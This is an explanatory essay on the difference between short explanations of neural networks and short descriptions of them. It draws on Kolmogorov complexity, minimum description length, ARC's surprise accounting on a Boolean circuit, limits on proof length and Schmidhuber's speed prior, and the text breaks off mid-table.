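# Short explanations of neural networks and short descriptions of neural networks: are they the same thing?

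## What can a simplicity prior be about: a network, its behaviour, or an explanation?

A simplicity prior favours candidates with shorter descriptions before any evidence comes in. It is a formal version of Occam's razor, used to choose between hypotheses that fit the same data. In machine learning the candidates are usually models. A neural network is a function whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit the training data. Many settings of the weights may fit equally well, and a simplicity prior favours those that take fewer bits to write down.

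Interpretability researchers also generally prefer brevity, but in explanations of why a trained network behaves as it does. A preference for brevity can therefore apply to a network or to an explanation of that network. The two preferences may not favour the same networks, although it is easy to assume that they do.

### A proposal from 2022

*A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2022) collects 19 arguments for why mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer the computation inside a network, might reduce the risks from advanced AI. Nanda called the post's contents scattered and early-stage. One entry, credited to Tao Lin, concerns eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows rather than what a human would believe. It briefly suggests using the length of the shortest interpretability explanation of the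 model's behaviours as a training loss, so that training favours models with shorter explanations. The hope was that such models would be less likely to contain a simulation of a human.

In the comments under Nanda's list, a reader asked how the proposed loss differed from an ordinary simplicity prior. The question is fair, because if the shortest account of what a network does is just the shortest program with the same behaviour, the loss is a familiar complexity penalty. A commenter replied that an explanation is the reason why a thing happens, though they admitted that this sense was intuitive and underspecified. They wrote that a program is a very good compression of how it responds to inputs but does not justify why it responds that way, so a prior over program length is not a prior over explanation length. They gave a few examples from arithmetic and cryptography. Another commenter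 also distinguished models from explanations, and suggested that a preference for simple explanations looks a bit more like a preference for short running times. This commenter did not understand exactly what the others meant by an explanation either.

That last complaint still applies. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for splitting a network's weights into simple parts, and one section of its discussion is titled "Interpretability demands Minimum Description Length, but of what kind of description?"

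### Four objects in one small network

A toy case helps to keep the candidates for "short" apart. Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units, a and b, between the inputs and the output y. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant, and replaces a negative result with zero. One way to set the weights, which can go by the name of the sum network, is

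a = max(0, x₁ + x₂), b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), y = a − 2b.

Another setting, the difference network, is

a = max(0, x₁ − x₂), b = max(0, x₂ − x₁), y = a + b.

| Inputs x₁, x₂ | Sum network: a, b | Difference network: a, b | Output y of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The weights are the most concrete of the four objects. Each network here has nine, counting the constants and the zeros, so at 32 bits each they take 288 bits to write down. Many weight settings produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling everything that goes into a hidden unit and halving the weight that leads out of it doesn't change the output. Some of these settings will have shorter descriptions than others.

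A prior can also be about the function that the weights compute. Here that function is "exclusive or", which outputs 1 when exactly one input is 1. Given a fixed order for the input pairs, four bits (0, 1, 1, 0) describe it completely. Both networks compute it, so a prior that depends only on the function does not distinguish between them.

A network's computation on one input is distinct from both the network and its behaviour. When both inputs are 1, the sum network computes a = 2 and b = 1, then outputs 2 − 2 = 0. The difference network also outputs 0, but both of its intermediate values are 0. A computation trace is the full list of these intermediate steps.

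Finally, a simplicity prior can be about a statement of why the function has some property. For example, swapping the two inputs never changes the output. In the sum network, this is because both hidden units depend only on the sum of the inputs, which is the same in either order. This explanation would hold whatever numbers replaced the −1 and the −2. It is false for the difference network, where swapping the inputs swaps the values of a and b, and the output adds a and b with equal weight. So two networks can compute the same function and still need different explanations of one of its properties. Someone with only the four-row table of outputs could check the symmetry but would have neither explanation.

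### From lengths to priors

A simplicity prior can be defined using a language in which every candidate has a binary description and no complete description is the beginning of another. A candidate with a description of L bits gets weight 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves its weight. Because no description begins another, the weights add up to at most 1 and can serve as probabilities. In Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of induction, the candidates are programs. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) describes a program's probability in this theory as decaying exponentially in its length.

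The corresponding measure of length is Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs an object and halts. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates it with sequences of 10,000 bits. If the sequence is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, a one-line loop prints it. If the sequence comes from tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints it almost certainly has to contain the whole sequence, so it is about as long as the sequence. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, extend the definition to functions by defining K(f) as the length of the shortest program that computes f.

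A program that contains a network's weights and a general routine for running networks computes the network's function, so K(f) can exceed the complexity of the weights by at most the length of that routine. No such bound holds in the other direction, because weights may carry detail that doesn't affect any output. The number of weights is also a poor guide to their complexity, since Shaw and colleagues point out that networks often compress to much less than their parameter count would suggest.

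All of this depends on the language. A program may be short in one language and long in another, and the standard reassurance is the invariance theorem. In the form that *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives, a suitable universal machine U has, for every other machine T, a constant b_T such that

C_U(x) ≤ C_T(x) + b_T for every x,

where C is the length of the shortest program for x on the machine in question. It follows that the shortest LISP program for a string and the shortest Python program for it differ in length by no more than a fixed amount, whatever the string. The reason is mundane. To run a program from another language, put an interpreter for that language in front of it; *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) reads the constant as the length of such an interpreter. Kolmogorov himself thought that for something like the text of *War and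 Peace* the complexity was as good as unique.

The invariance theorem is much less reassuring for small objects. The exclusive-or table has four bits, and any realistic interpreter is far longer than that, so the theorem leaves open which of two such tables is simpler. Grünwald gives this as one of two reasons why the idealised theory is not applicable in practice, because with small samples the choice of hypothesis may depend on arbitrary details of a language's syntax. His other reason is that Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, since no program can find the shortest program for every input. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* notes that on finite data one could choose a language to fit any measure of simplicity one liked. Most explanations that people can read are short enough for the theorem's constant to matter.

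Kolmogorov complexity also differs from written length. A computation trace can be generated by running the network on the input and printing each step, so its Kolmogorov complexity is low whenever the network and the input are simple, even if the printout would fill a book. Anyone who calls a trace a long explanation means its written length, and the commenters under Nanda's post presumably used "length" in that sense.

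### Hypothesis plus data

A short description is no use if it describes the wrong thing, so a simplicity prior needs a partner that measures fit. The minimum description length (MDL) principle supplies one in the same currency. In its simplest form, the two-part code, the best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D|H),

where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) the number needed to describe the data with the hypothesis already in hand. Grünwald's example is fitting a curve to points. A straight line is cheap to describe but leaves large errors to list. A polynomial with as many coefficients as there are points leaves no errors, but the coefficients themselves are expensive, and the curve follows the noise. The sum is smallest somewhere between.

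For hypotheses that assign probabilities, the one reasonable choice for the second term is L(D|H) = −log₂ P(D|H). If a hypothesis assigns each correct label a probability of one half, this term is one bit per label, or 1,000 bits for 1,000 labels. If it assigns each correct label a probability of 0.99, the term is about 14.5 bits in total. The better predictor therefore has the shorter total description if its own description is less than about 985 bits longer. The first term has no such natural choice. The same hypothesis can be very long under one code and quite short under another, and Grünwald warns that without a further principle for choosing the code, the procedure risks becoming arbitrary.

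Shaw and colleagues write the two-part code for neural networks in a way that shows exactly where the prior enters. A sender and a receiver both have the inputs X, and the sender must transmit the labels Y. The sender first transmits a hypothesis h, such as a setting of the weights, and then the labels, at a total cost of

−log₂ α(h) − log₂ p(Y | X; m(h)).

Here α is a prior over hypotheses and m is the map from a hypothesis to the function it computes. A code length is the negative log of a prior probability, so choosing a code for the weights means choosing a prior over them. The sum network and the difference network are two values of h with the same m(h), so the labels take the same number of bits to send with either network, and any preference between the two has to come from α. Shaw and colleagues prove that there are codes whose shortest total length, for any dataset, is within an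 additive constant of the minimum over functions of K(f) − log₂ p(Y | X; f). Under such a code, at least one setting of the weights for each function has a length close to the function's complexity. Other settings that compute the same function may have much longer codes.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) applies the same two-part code to explanations. Whereas Shaw and colleagues treat the network as the hypothesis and the labels as the data, Gauderis and colleagues treat what the network computes as the data and an interpretation of the network in human-understandable terms as the hypothesis. L(H) is then the complexity of the explanation, and L(D|H) is the length of the corrections needed to make the explanation match the model. Both are applications of MDL, but they measure different objects, and a low total in one does not by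 itself imply a low total in the other.

Fit and complexity also trade off differently for networks than for data from the world. Data from the world are noisy, so a statistician accepts some misfit in return for a simpler curve. A trained network is fully available for inspection, so Gauderis and colleagues separate the two terms by requiring a set level of fit and then minimising complexity among the explanations that reach it. The complexity term remains awkward. The hypotheses may include any statement a human could interpret, and they concede that complexity then depends on the interpreter's goals, priors and computational abilities. The invariance theorem is about general-purpose programming languages, and it is not obvious that it helps here.

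### What makes something an explanation, and a faithful one

Compressing a description is not enough to make it an explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, observe that a zip file does not obviously give more understanding than the file it compresses. They take a scientific explanation to be an answer to a "why" question. They count an explanation as valid in mechanistic interpretability if it is about the network itself and not the software around it (model-level), refers to real entities and not convenient fictions (ontic), traces a continuous chain from cause to effect (causal-mechanistic), and is open to refutation (falsifiable). The account of the symmetry in the sum network meets these conditions because it refers to actual units, shows how the inputs reach them, and would be wrong if one of the input weights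 differed from the others.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguished an explanation's faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the model's real reasoning process, from its plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this distinction, along with their view that faithfulness comes in degrees. It also cites a test that catches explanations that are merely plausible. If the explanation method's output stays the same after the model's weights are randomised, the method was not explaining that model.

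Ayonrinde and Jaburi divide faithfulness further. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match. An explanation meets this requirement to the extent that the activations it gives at each layer are close to the model's own on a given distribution of inputs. The difference network's formulas, used as an explanation of the sum network, would be behaviourally faithful on all four inputs but would give the wrong values for the hidden units on two of them, (0, 1) and (1, 1). The explanation's outputs can also be wrong outside these four inputs. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 0, the sum network outputs 0 and the difference network outputs 2.

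Gauderis and colleagues set an even stricter requirement, that the explanation contain enough detail to reconstruct what each explained component computes, within a chosen tolerance. How strict the requirement should be depends on what the explanation is for. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that a guarantee about a safety-critical system may need a more precise explanation than monitoring or steering does.

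These conditions don't exclude explanations that are correct but useless. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation as a simplified causal model of a circuit (the part of a network that performs some task) whose output stays within an error η of the circuit's output on that task. By this definition, every circuit is an interpretation of itself with zero error, and a circuit can have several interpretations at different levels of abstraction. The computation trace is similar. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, calls it the "straightforward explanation" because one exists for any network on any input. The trace satisfies all four conditions of validity and is perfectly faithful, but it is far too long.

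## Is a short explanation the same thing as a short description of the network?

A short explanation of a network is not the same thing as a short description of it. Some short programs take a long time to explain, and one sentence can explain some properties of networks with billions of weights. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Wilkenfeld (2019), connect understanding with compression, which makes short explanations and short descriptions easy to confuse. On this view, someone understands a series of observations if they have an explanation that is more concise than the observations and lets them reproduce or predict them. A short program that reproduces a network's outputs seems to qualify, but it doesn't explain why the outputs have some property, and that explanation can be far longer or far shorter than the program.

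### Short programs with long explanations

The commenter under *A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability* who distinguished programs from explanations gave three examples, some more convincing than others. In one, about prime numbers, the axioms of arithmetic fit on a page, and a few lines of code will list the primes for as long as the computer runs. The axioms imply that the number of primes up to N is close to N / ln N when N is large. For N = 1,000,000, the formula gives about 72,400, and the true count is 78,498. A list of axioms would not satisfy someone who asks why the primes have this frequency. The commenter argued that the justification has to include the axioms and is longer than they are.

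As with a computation trace, the extra length of the written proof doesn't add to its Kolmogorov complexity. A program containing only the axioms, the theorem and a search routine can try every possible proof in order of length until it finds one that proves the theorem. Someone given only this program would have to wait an extremely long time for it to print anything.

The written explanation also gets shorter if it doesn't have to be a proof. For example, a number N is prime if no prime up to √N divides it, and each prime p divides one in every p numbers. If these divisibilities were independent, the chance that none of these primes divided N would be the product of (1 − 1/p) over the primes up to √N, which is about 1.12 / ln N for large N. This explains in a few lines why the primes thin out in proportion to 1 / ln N, but it overestimates their number by about 12% because the divisibilities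 are not quite independent.

A researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that works on the theory of AI alignment, discusses a related case, the share of numbers below 2³⁰ that have an even number of prime factors. If each number is equally likely to have an even or odd number of prime factors, independently of the others, the share should be close to one half. Mathematicians have proved the equal split with fairly advanced methods, but they have not proved the independence. So a heuristic argument like this one can be much shorter than a proof, and can exist where there is no proof.

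The commenter's next example was code golf, a contest in which programmers try to solve a problem in as few characters as possible. The explanation of why a golfed program works is often longer than the program. Take the Fibonacci numbers, which start with F(0) = 0 and F(1) = 1, and in which each later number is the sum of the two before it. A loop that starts from the pair (0, 1) and replaces (a, b) with (b, a + b) n times takes about 35 characters in the language Python. The following formula takes 27:

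F(n) = (X^(n+1) mod (X² − X − 1)) mod X, where X = 2^(n+1).

Here "mod" means the remainder after division. For n = 4, X is 32. Dividing 32⁵ by 991 leaves a remainder of 163, and dividing 163 by 32 leaves a remainder of 3, which is F(4).

The loop needs almost no explanation because it follows the definition of the Fibonacci numbers. The formula works because taking remainders after division by X² − X − 1 lets us replace X² with X + 1. Multiplying aX + b by X then gives (a + b)X + a, which is a Fibonacci step. After n + 1 multiplications the result is F(n+1)X + F(n), and the last operation removes the multiple of X, leaving F(n). We also have to check that X is large enough for F(n+1)X + F(n) to be the true remainder. So the formula is the shorter program, but it needs a longer explanation than the loop.

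The commenter limited the claim about code golf to explanations in English, and the length of an explanation does depend on the language and on what the reader already knows. Someone who has studied modular arithmetic needs a shorter one. But I would expect the formula to take longer to explain than the loop in other languages too, because an explanation of the formula has to mention the Fibonacci step, which is all the loop does, and then say how the remainders carry it out.

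The cryptographic example is the most convincing. SHA-512 is a hash function that turns a text of any length into 512 bits that look random. A program that computes the SHA-512 hash of the first 2,000 primes needs only a few lines to list the primes and about a page to define the function. But the commenter thought the shortest explanation of why the hash is some particular string x probably has to include a full computation trace. Written in decimal without separators, the primes have 8,574 digits, which SHA-512 processes in 68 blocks of 80 rounds each. Each round produces two new 64-bit numbers, so recording only these takes about 700,000 bits.

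Cryptographers designed SHA-512 so that no one would find a shortcut, but nobody has proved that there isn't one, so the word "probably" is needed. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* lists the behaviour of certain hash functions among the phenomena that seem to arise from a lack of structure, and notes that proving a lack of structure is very hard.

### Proofs longer than any computable bound

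If an explanation has to be a proof, the gap can be much larger than in these examples. Suppose we want to prove that programs halt, using a formal theory that includes arithmetic and proves only true statements about which programs halt. If, for some computable function f, every halting program of length n had a proof of halting with at most f(n) symbols, then we could decide whether any program halts by checking every string of up to f(n) symbols to see if it is such a proof. Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can decide this. So for every computable f, however fast it grows, there is a halting program of some length n whose shortest proof of halting has more than f(n) symbols. A proof does exist, because we can write out the program's run step by step.

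Calude and Staiger, in *Long and short proofs*, study the gap between the length of a theorem and the length of its shortest proof. They conclude that a theorem with a long proof may still be unimportant or even trivial. Buss, in *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*, uses a sentence asserting that it has no short proof. If a theory had a short proof of this sentence, it could also verify that proof and so refute the sentence, which a consistent theory cannot do. The sentence is therefore true and has only long proofs. The cutoff for "short" can be a very large number with a short definition, so a short sentence can require a very long proof.

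*Upper-Bounding Proof Length with the Busy Beaver* (Lacerda, 2014) uses the Busy Beaver function to bound how long the shortest proof of a theorem of a given length can be. The function is roughly the longest time that any halting program of a given length can run. No program can compute it, so the bound doesn't help someone decide when to stop looking for a proof.

Proof length also has nothing like the invariance theorem. *Length of proofs*, a post to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, notes that a stronger set of axioms can shorten the proofs of some theorems by any computable function one chooses. It also gives finite forms of Kruskal's theorem, a result about trees, as examples of short theorems with only extremely long proofs. These are ordinary mathematical statements that do not refer to themselves.

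For neural networks with inputs of a fixed size, there is a computable bound on how long a proof needs to be. Running the network on every possible input answers any question about its outputs, so for n binary inputs a proof never needs more than 2ⁿ computation traces. With 1,000 inputs, though, nobody could write down a proof of that length.

### Large networks with short explanations

A language model usually ends with a step called softmax. The model has a score for each possible next word, and softmax exponentiates each score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentiated scores. The resulting probabilities add up to 1 because of the division. This fully explains that property for every input without mentioning any of the model's weights.

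Similarly, the sum network is symmetric because each hidden unit gives both inputs equal weight. This explanation requires two of the network's nine numbers to match two others and leaves the other seven free, so at 32 bits per number, 224 of the 288 bits are unspecified. The same sentence would explain the symmetry of a network of the same kind with 1,000 hidden units, which has 4,001 numbers and takes 128,032 bits to describe.

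A short explanation can also cover only a network's typical behaviour. Another commenter under Nanda's list pointed out that one input to a complicated computation may almost always determine the output, at least in the cases that matter. Someone who knows this can explain most of the outputs without following the rest of the computation.

These explanations are short because each is about one property. Someone who knows why a language model's probabilities add up to 1 still cannot predict its next word. The sentence about the 1,000 hidden units also relies on 1,000 separate equalities between weights. These would be extremely unlikely in a network with random weights, and the sentence's word count does not reflect that.

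### ARC's Boolean circuit

ARC's surprise accounting does register such coincidences. ARC developed it for heuristic explanations, which take parts of a network to be unrelated until someone points out a relation. Such an explanation is open to revision, unlike a proof. Its score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

The surprise of the explanation is the amount of coincidence in its assumptions. An assumption that would hold by chance with probability p adds log₂(1/p) bits. The surprise given the explanation is the coincidence that remains in the behaviour once we accept the assumptions. An explanation is better when the sum of these two surprises is lower.

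ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs, each TRUE or FALSE. In the top half, four gates combine the inputs in pairs, two gates combine the results, and one gate combines those. The bottom half has the same shape and uses the same inputs. A final OR gate joins the halves, and NOT gates sit on some of the wires. The arrangement looks random, but the circuit outputs TRUE on all 256 possible inputs.

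With no explanation, each of the 256 outputs could have been TRUE or FALSE, so the surprise is 256 bits. A very simple explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Stating this takes 1 bit, because the gate could equally have been an AND. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so the surprise of each output falls to log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 0.415 bits. The surprise for all 256 outputs is then 106.25 bits, and adding the 1 bit for the explanation gives a total of 107.25 bits.

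The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each wire into a gate in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half, and the two wires into the final gate form another pair, making 15 pairs in all. In the eight pairs that carry the circuit's inputs, exactly one wire has a NOT. In the other seven, either both wires have one or neither does. Including this pattern in the explanation adds 15 bits, and the bit for the final gate brings the total to 16.

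The pattern makes matching wires tend to carry opposite values. The correlation between them is −1 at the first layer of gates and halves at each layer after that, because the AND and OR gates still count as random at this stage. A matching pair of gates preserves the opposition if one is an AND and the other an OR, and roughly destroys it if they are the same. At the final gate the correlation is −0.125, which raises the probability of TRUE from 0.75 to 0.78125. The remaining surprise is 91.17 bits and the total is 107.17, so the extra 15 bits barely reduce the total.

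The last pattern is that each AND in the top half is matched by an OR in the bottom half, and vice versa. Noticing this for seven pairs of gates takes 7 bits, which brings the total to 23. By De Morgan's laws, the negation of "p AND q" is "(NOT p) OR (NOT q)", so we now know that the bottom half is the negation of the top half. Anything joined by OR to its own negation is TRUE, so no surprise remains.

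| What the explanation points out | Bits assumed | Bits left unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

The circuit's designer had chosen the top half at random, copied and negated it, and joined the halves. ARC therefore expected no better explanation unless the construction was accidentally redundant, which it was. Suppose the wires into the final gate have no NOTs and the last gate of each half is an OR. One half then has the form "p OR q" and the other "(NOT p) OR (NOT q)", and joining them still always gives TRUE. Only two ANDs would fail. Three of the four possible pairings work, so the assumption about this pair needs only log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits instead of 1. The same reasoning applies to the other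 six pairs, except that two ORs are the failing combination when an odd number of NOTs lies between the pair and the output. This reduces the total to about 18.9 bits. ARC's explanation describes how the designer built the circuit, which is slightly more than the behaviour requires.

With the wiring fixed, writing out the circuit takes 45 bits, one for each of the 15 gates (AND or OR) and one for each of the 30 wires (NOT or no NOT). ARC does not give this count. ARC's explanation fixes 23 of the 45 bits. The other 22 specify the types of the seven gates in the top half and whether there is a NOT on one wire from each of the 15 pairs. These bits can take any value, so about 4.2 million different circuits share the same explanation.

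The circuit takes 45 bits to describe and its explanation takes 23, but the function it computes, "always TRUE", takes almost none. An MDL search for the best account of the 256 outputs would discard the circuit and keep the constant, but the constant doesn't explain why this circuit always outputs TRUE.

### Why 23 bits is not the length of a sentence

The sentence "The bottom half is the negation of the top half." has 48 characters, or 336 bits at 7 bits per character, and it states the pattern without describing the final gate. The figure of 23 bits instead measures how unlikely the pattern would be in a random circuit, where its probability is 2⁻²³, or about one in 8.4 million.

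The two quantities also grow differently. For a circuit of the same design with 1,024 inputs, the sentence would be the same length, but the explanation would assume 3,071 bits of coincidence. The sentence is short because English has a word for negation and the reader knows how to apply it to a circuit of any size.

Short explanations are still connected to description length. Once the pattern is known, a person can write out the circuit in 22 bits instead of 45, which saves exactly the 23 bits that the explanation assumes. Telecom Paris' *Simplicity Theory* similarly defines an event's unexpectedness as the complexity of generating it minus the complexity of describing it. But the length of the sentence stating the pattern has to be subtracted from the saving. A 336-bit sentence that saves 23 bits makes the total description longer, but with 1,024 inputs the same sentence saves 3,071 bits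 and makes it much shorter. Surprise accounting therefore counts against the explanation the same bits that a simplicity prior over circuits counts in the circuit's favor.

The number 23 depends on what "a random circuit" means. In a discussion of the post, Hilton agreed that the 1 bit for the final OR gate came from a somewhat arbitrary choice to consider only AND and OR gates. If a third type of gate had been equally likely, the OR would have accounted for log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. He called this assumption a "reference class" and described its arbitrariness as one obstacle to making surprise accounting formal. Choosing a reference class is much like choosing a code for hypotheses in MDL.

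One way to separate a pattern from the free bits is a measure called sophistication. The researcher at ARC explains it with the example of a random string, which has a Kolmogorov complexity about equal to its length, even though the only important fact about it is that it's random. Informally, a string's sophistication is the length of the shortest program that specifies a set in which the string looks typical. For the circuit, the set could be the 4.2 million circuits that share the pattern, and the 22 free bits specify one of them. Sophistication is closer than Kolmogorov complexity to what people want from an explanation, because it ignores the random part. The same researcher says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type.

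### When is a computation trace good enough?

For the Boolean circuit, a computation trace on one input records the outputs of 15 gates, so the traces for all 256 inputs record 3,840 values. Together they prove that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but a reader could check every line and never notice that one half of the circuit negates the other. A trace doesn't show which steps the result depends on, and the trace for one input may not help the reader understand what the circuit does on another.

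Even one trace of a language model is too long for a person to read. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, consider a different trivial explanation, the list of the model's weights. A model with 7 billion weights at 8 bits each takes 56 billion bits. They estimate that a person reading day and night could read about 4 billion bits a year, so the list would take 14 years. A full trace would take even longer, because a typical model performs about one multiplication per weight for every word or part of a word it processes. The trace for a single word would be at least about as long as the list of weights.

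Sometimes there may be no better explanation than a lookup table. ARC asks whether a lookup table is a valid explanation of the behaviour of a network that has memorised facts. If the network generalises in some way, an explanation that uses this may have a lower total surprise. If no such explanation exists, the lookup table is good enough.

Under surprise accounting, the fact that the hash of the primes is x carries 512 bits of surprise, compared with about 700,000 bits for the trace. ARC would not expect to do better than treating a hash function's output as random. Surprise accounting counts coincidences, and the rounds of SHA-512 contain none that anyone knows of. The commenter's example therefore depends on taking an explanation to be a derivation of x, since the question of whether anything about x is remarkable has a very short answer.

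### Limits on complete explanations

The short explanations so far have each covered a single property, but an explanation of everything a network does can be used as a program. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) defines explanations as programs and shows that any explanation with lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model must give the wrong output for some input. This follows almost directly from the definitions, because a simpler explanation that was right for every input would be a program for the model's function shorter than the shortest possible one.

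Suzuki and Wang prove a less obvious result, which connects the length of an explanation to how well the AI performs. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed interpreter program can use it to compute the probabilities of the AI's outputs to any precision. Let Q(y|x) be the probability that the AI gives output y on input x, and let ℓ be the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation of what it does on x. C(y|x) is the length of the shortest program that produces y when given x. Then on average, over the inputs and the correct outputs,

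−log Q(y|x) + ℓ + 2 log(ℓ + 1) ≥ C(y|x) + c,

where c is a constant that does not depend on the AI. The reason is that the explanation gives the probabilities, and with the probabilities one can encode y in about −log Q(y|x) bits. The explanation and the code for y together make a program that produces y, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest such program. The logarithm of ℓ pays for marking where the explanation ends.

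If the correct outputs are complex and the AI predicts them well, a completely faithful explanation has to be long. Suppose the correct outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the AI encodes them in 2,000. The explanation then needs roughly 8,000 bits, leaving aside the smaller terms. If it is shorter, either the AI performs worse or the explanation leaves out part of its behaviour. Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining the parts that matter for the application. They also think AI governance should assume that explanations will always be incomplete.

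The inequality is weaker than this conclusion may suggest. In the example, 8,000 bits is only about 1,100 characters, less than a page. The shortest program for an output is never much longer than the output, so the inequality never implies that a single output needs an explanation much longer than itself. The bound is stronger for images, or for thousands of answers treated as one long output with one explanation covering them all. But Suzuki and Wang concede that there is little hope of computing the complexity term in practice, so the size of the bound for any real system is unknown.

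The theorem covers only completely faithful explanations; partly faithful ones are left to future work. It doesn't account for how long the interpreter takes to run. By default it concerns only the network's outputs, but one can include internal states by counting them as part of the output. It also applies only to explanations that determine all the probabilities, so it doesn't limit how short an explanation of why they add up to 1 can be.

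Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, defines an algorithm as a finite graph whose edges carry operations on abstract data. A program implements the algorithm if replacing each operation with a subprogram produces that program. For example, Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers uses remainders, which an implementation may compute by repeated subtraction. The full list of a neural network's matrices could count as an algorithm under this definition. Seiller thinks this goes against what people mean by the word, because an algorithm should be intelligible and much shorter than the programs that implement it.

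Seiller calls an algorithm succinct if its size is at most f(n) for a program of size n, where f grows more slowly than n. If f(n) is √n, a succinct algorithm for a program of size 1,000,000 has size at most 1,000. Such an algorithm, together with a fixed procedure for turning it into the program, shows that the program has low Kolmogorov complexity. He regards having a succinct algorithm as a strong form of explainability.

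Most programs do not have a succinct algorithm. There are fewer than 2^(f(n)+1) binary descriptions of length at most f(n), and each produces at most one program under the fixed procedure. The number of programs of length n grows roughly like 2ⁿ, so the proportion with a succinct algorithm tends to zero. This argument requires the procedure to be fixed, because otherwise a graph with a single edge could stand for any program, with the entire program as the implementation of that edge.

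Seiller infers that we should not expect a succinct algorithm for a network with generic weights. But trained networks are not generic, because training selects them for doing well on structured data. Shaw and colleagues noted that networks often compress far below their parameter count. The counting argument gives no estimate of how many trained networks have succinct algorithms.

Low Kolmogorov complexity doesn't guarantee a short explanation. A researcher at ARC gives the example of AlphaZero, a network that learned board games without a training set. In principle, a short program containing the rules of the games, the learning method and a random seed could reproduce all of its weights. Someone with that program could rerun the training and get every move AlphaZero would make, but still not know why it prefers one move to another.

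## How does a speed prior differ from a description-length prior?

A description-length prior weights a program by its length alone, while a speed prior also takes its running time into account. For example, a description-length prior gives a short program that repeats AlphaZero's training the same weight as a program of the same length that finishes in a second.

### Schmidhuber's speed prior

Solomonoff's theory of induction makes predictions from a mixture of all programs, weighting each program of length L by 2^(−L). Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, objected that this mixture, the universal prior, assigns high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, which he thought did not match the intuitive notion of simplicity. Under his alternative, the speed prior, the total probability of all data that take more than t steps to compute is at most proportional to 1/t.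 On the website Serious Science, he describes the speed prior as a reasonable way to turn limits on resources into probabilities. He also applies it to physics, assuming that some finite program computes the entire history of the universe.

Schmidhuber defined the speed prior using a procedure called FAST, which runs all programs in phases. In phase i, every program of length L up to i runs for 2^(i − L) steps, so a program that is one bit longer gets half as many steps. Each phase takes roughly twice as long as the one before. A program that needs t steps first finishes in phase L + log₂ t, rounded up. Schmidhuber gave phase i a probability of 2^(−i) and each program in it a weight of 2^(−L). The probability of some data is the sum of 2^(−i) × 2^(−L) over every phase i and every program that outputs the data in that phase.

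Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, showed that a program of length L that takes t steps has a total weight of 2^(−2L)/t, up to a constant factor. Length counts twice because a longer program finishes in a later phase and also has a smaller weight within that phase. They proposed a variant that counts length only once, with weight 2^(−L)/t.

### Kt and time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity

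The phase in which a program first finishes corresponds to an older measure, Levin's Kt. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, define it alongside time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity, which has a confusingly similar symbol:

Kt(x) = the minimum of |p| + log₂ t over all programs p that output x in t steps,

K^t(x) = the minimum of |p| over all programs p that output x within t steps.

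K^t uses a time limit t chosen in advance. It excludes programs that exceed the limit and gives no advantage to faster programs within it. Kt has no time limit, but adds one bit to a program's score each time the running time doubles, the same as for one more bit of program length.

The logarithm makes sense if we think of finding the program by trying every program of its length. There are about 2^L programs of length L, so running each of them for t steps takes about 2^L × t steps. The logarithm of this number is L + log₂ t, so Kt roughly measures the work of the search. Adding one bit to the length doubles this work, and so does doubling the running time.

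The two measures give very different complexities for AlphaZero's weights. If its training took 2^80 steps, Kt would add only 80 bits to the length of the program that repeats the training, so the weights would still count as simple. K^t with a time limit of 2^60 steps excludes this program, and unless there is some other shortcut, any program that outputs the weights within the limit has to store much of their content.

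### Three programs

Suppose three programs give the same correct answers to a set of questions, and each runs at a billion steps per second. Program A is 100 bits long and takes 2^60 steps per answer, or about 37 years. Program B is 130 bits long and takes 2^20 steps, or about a millisecond. Program C is a lookup table of 10,000 bits and takes 2^10 steps, or about a microsecond.

| What counts | A | B | C | Lowest |
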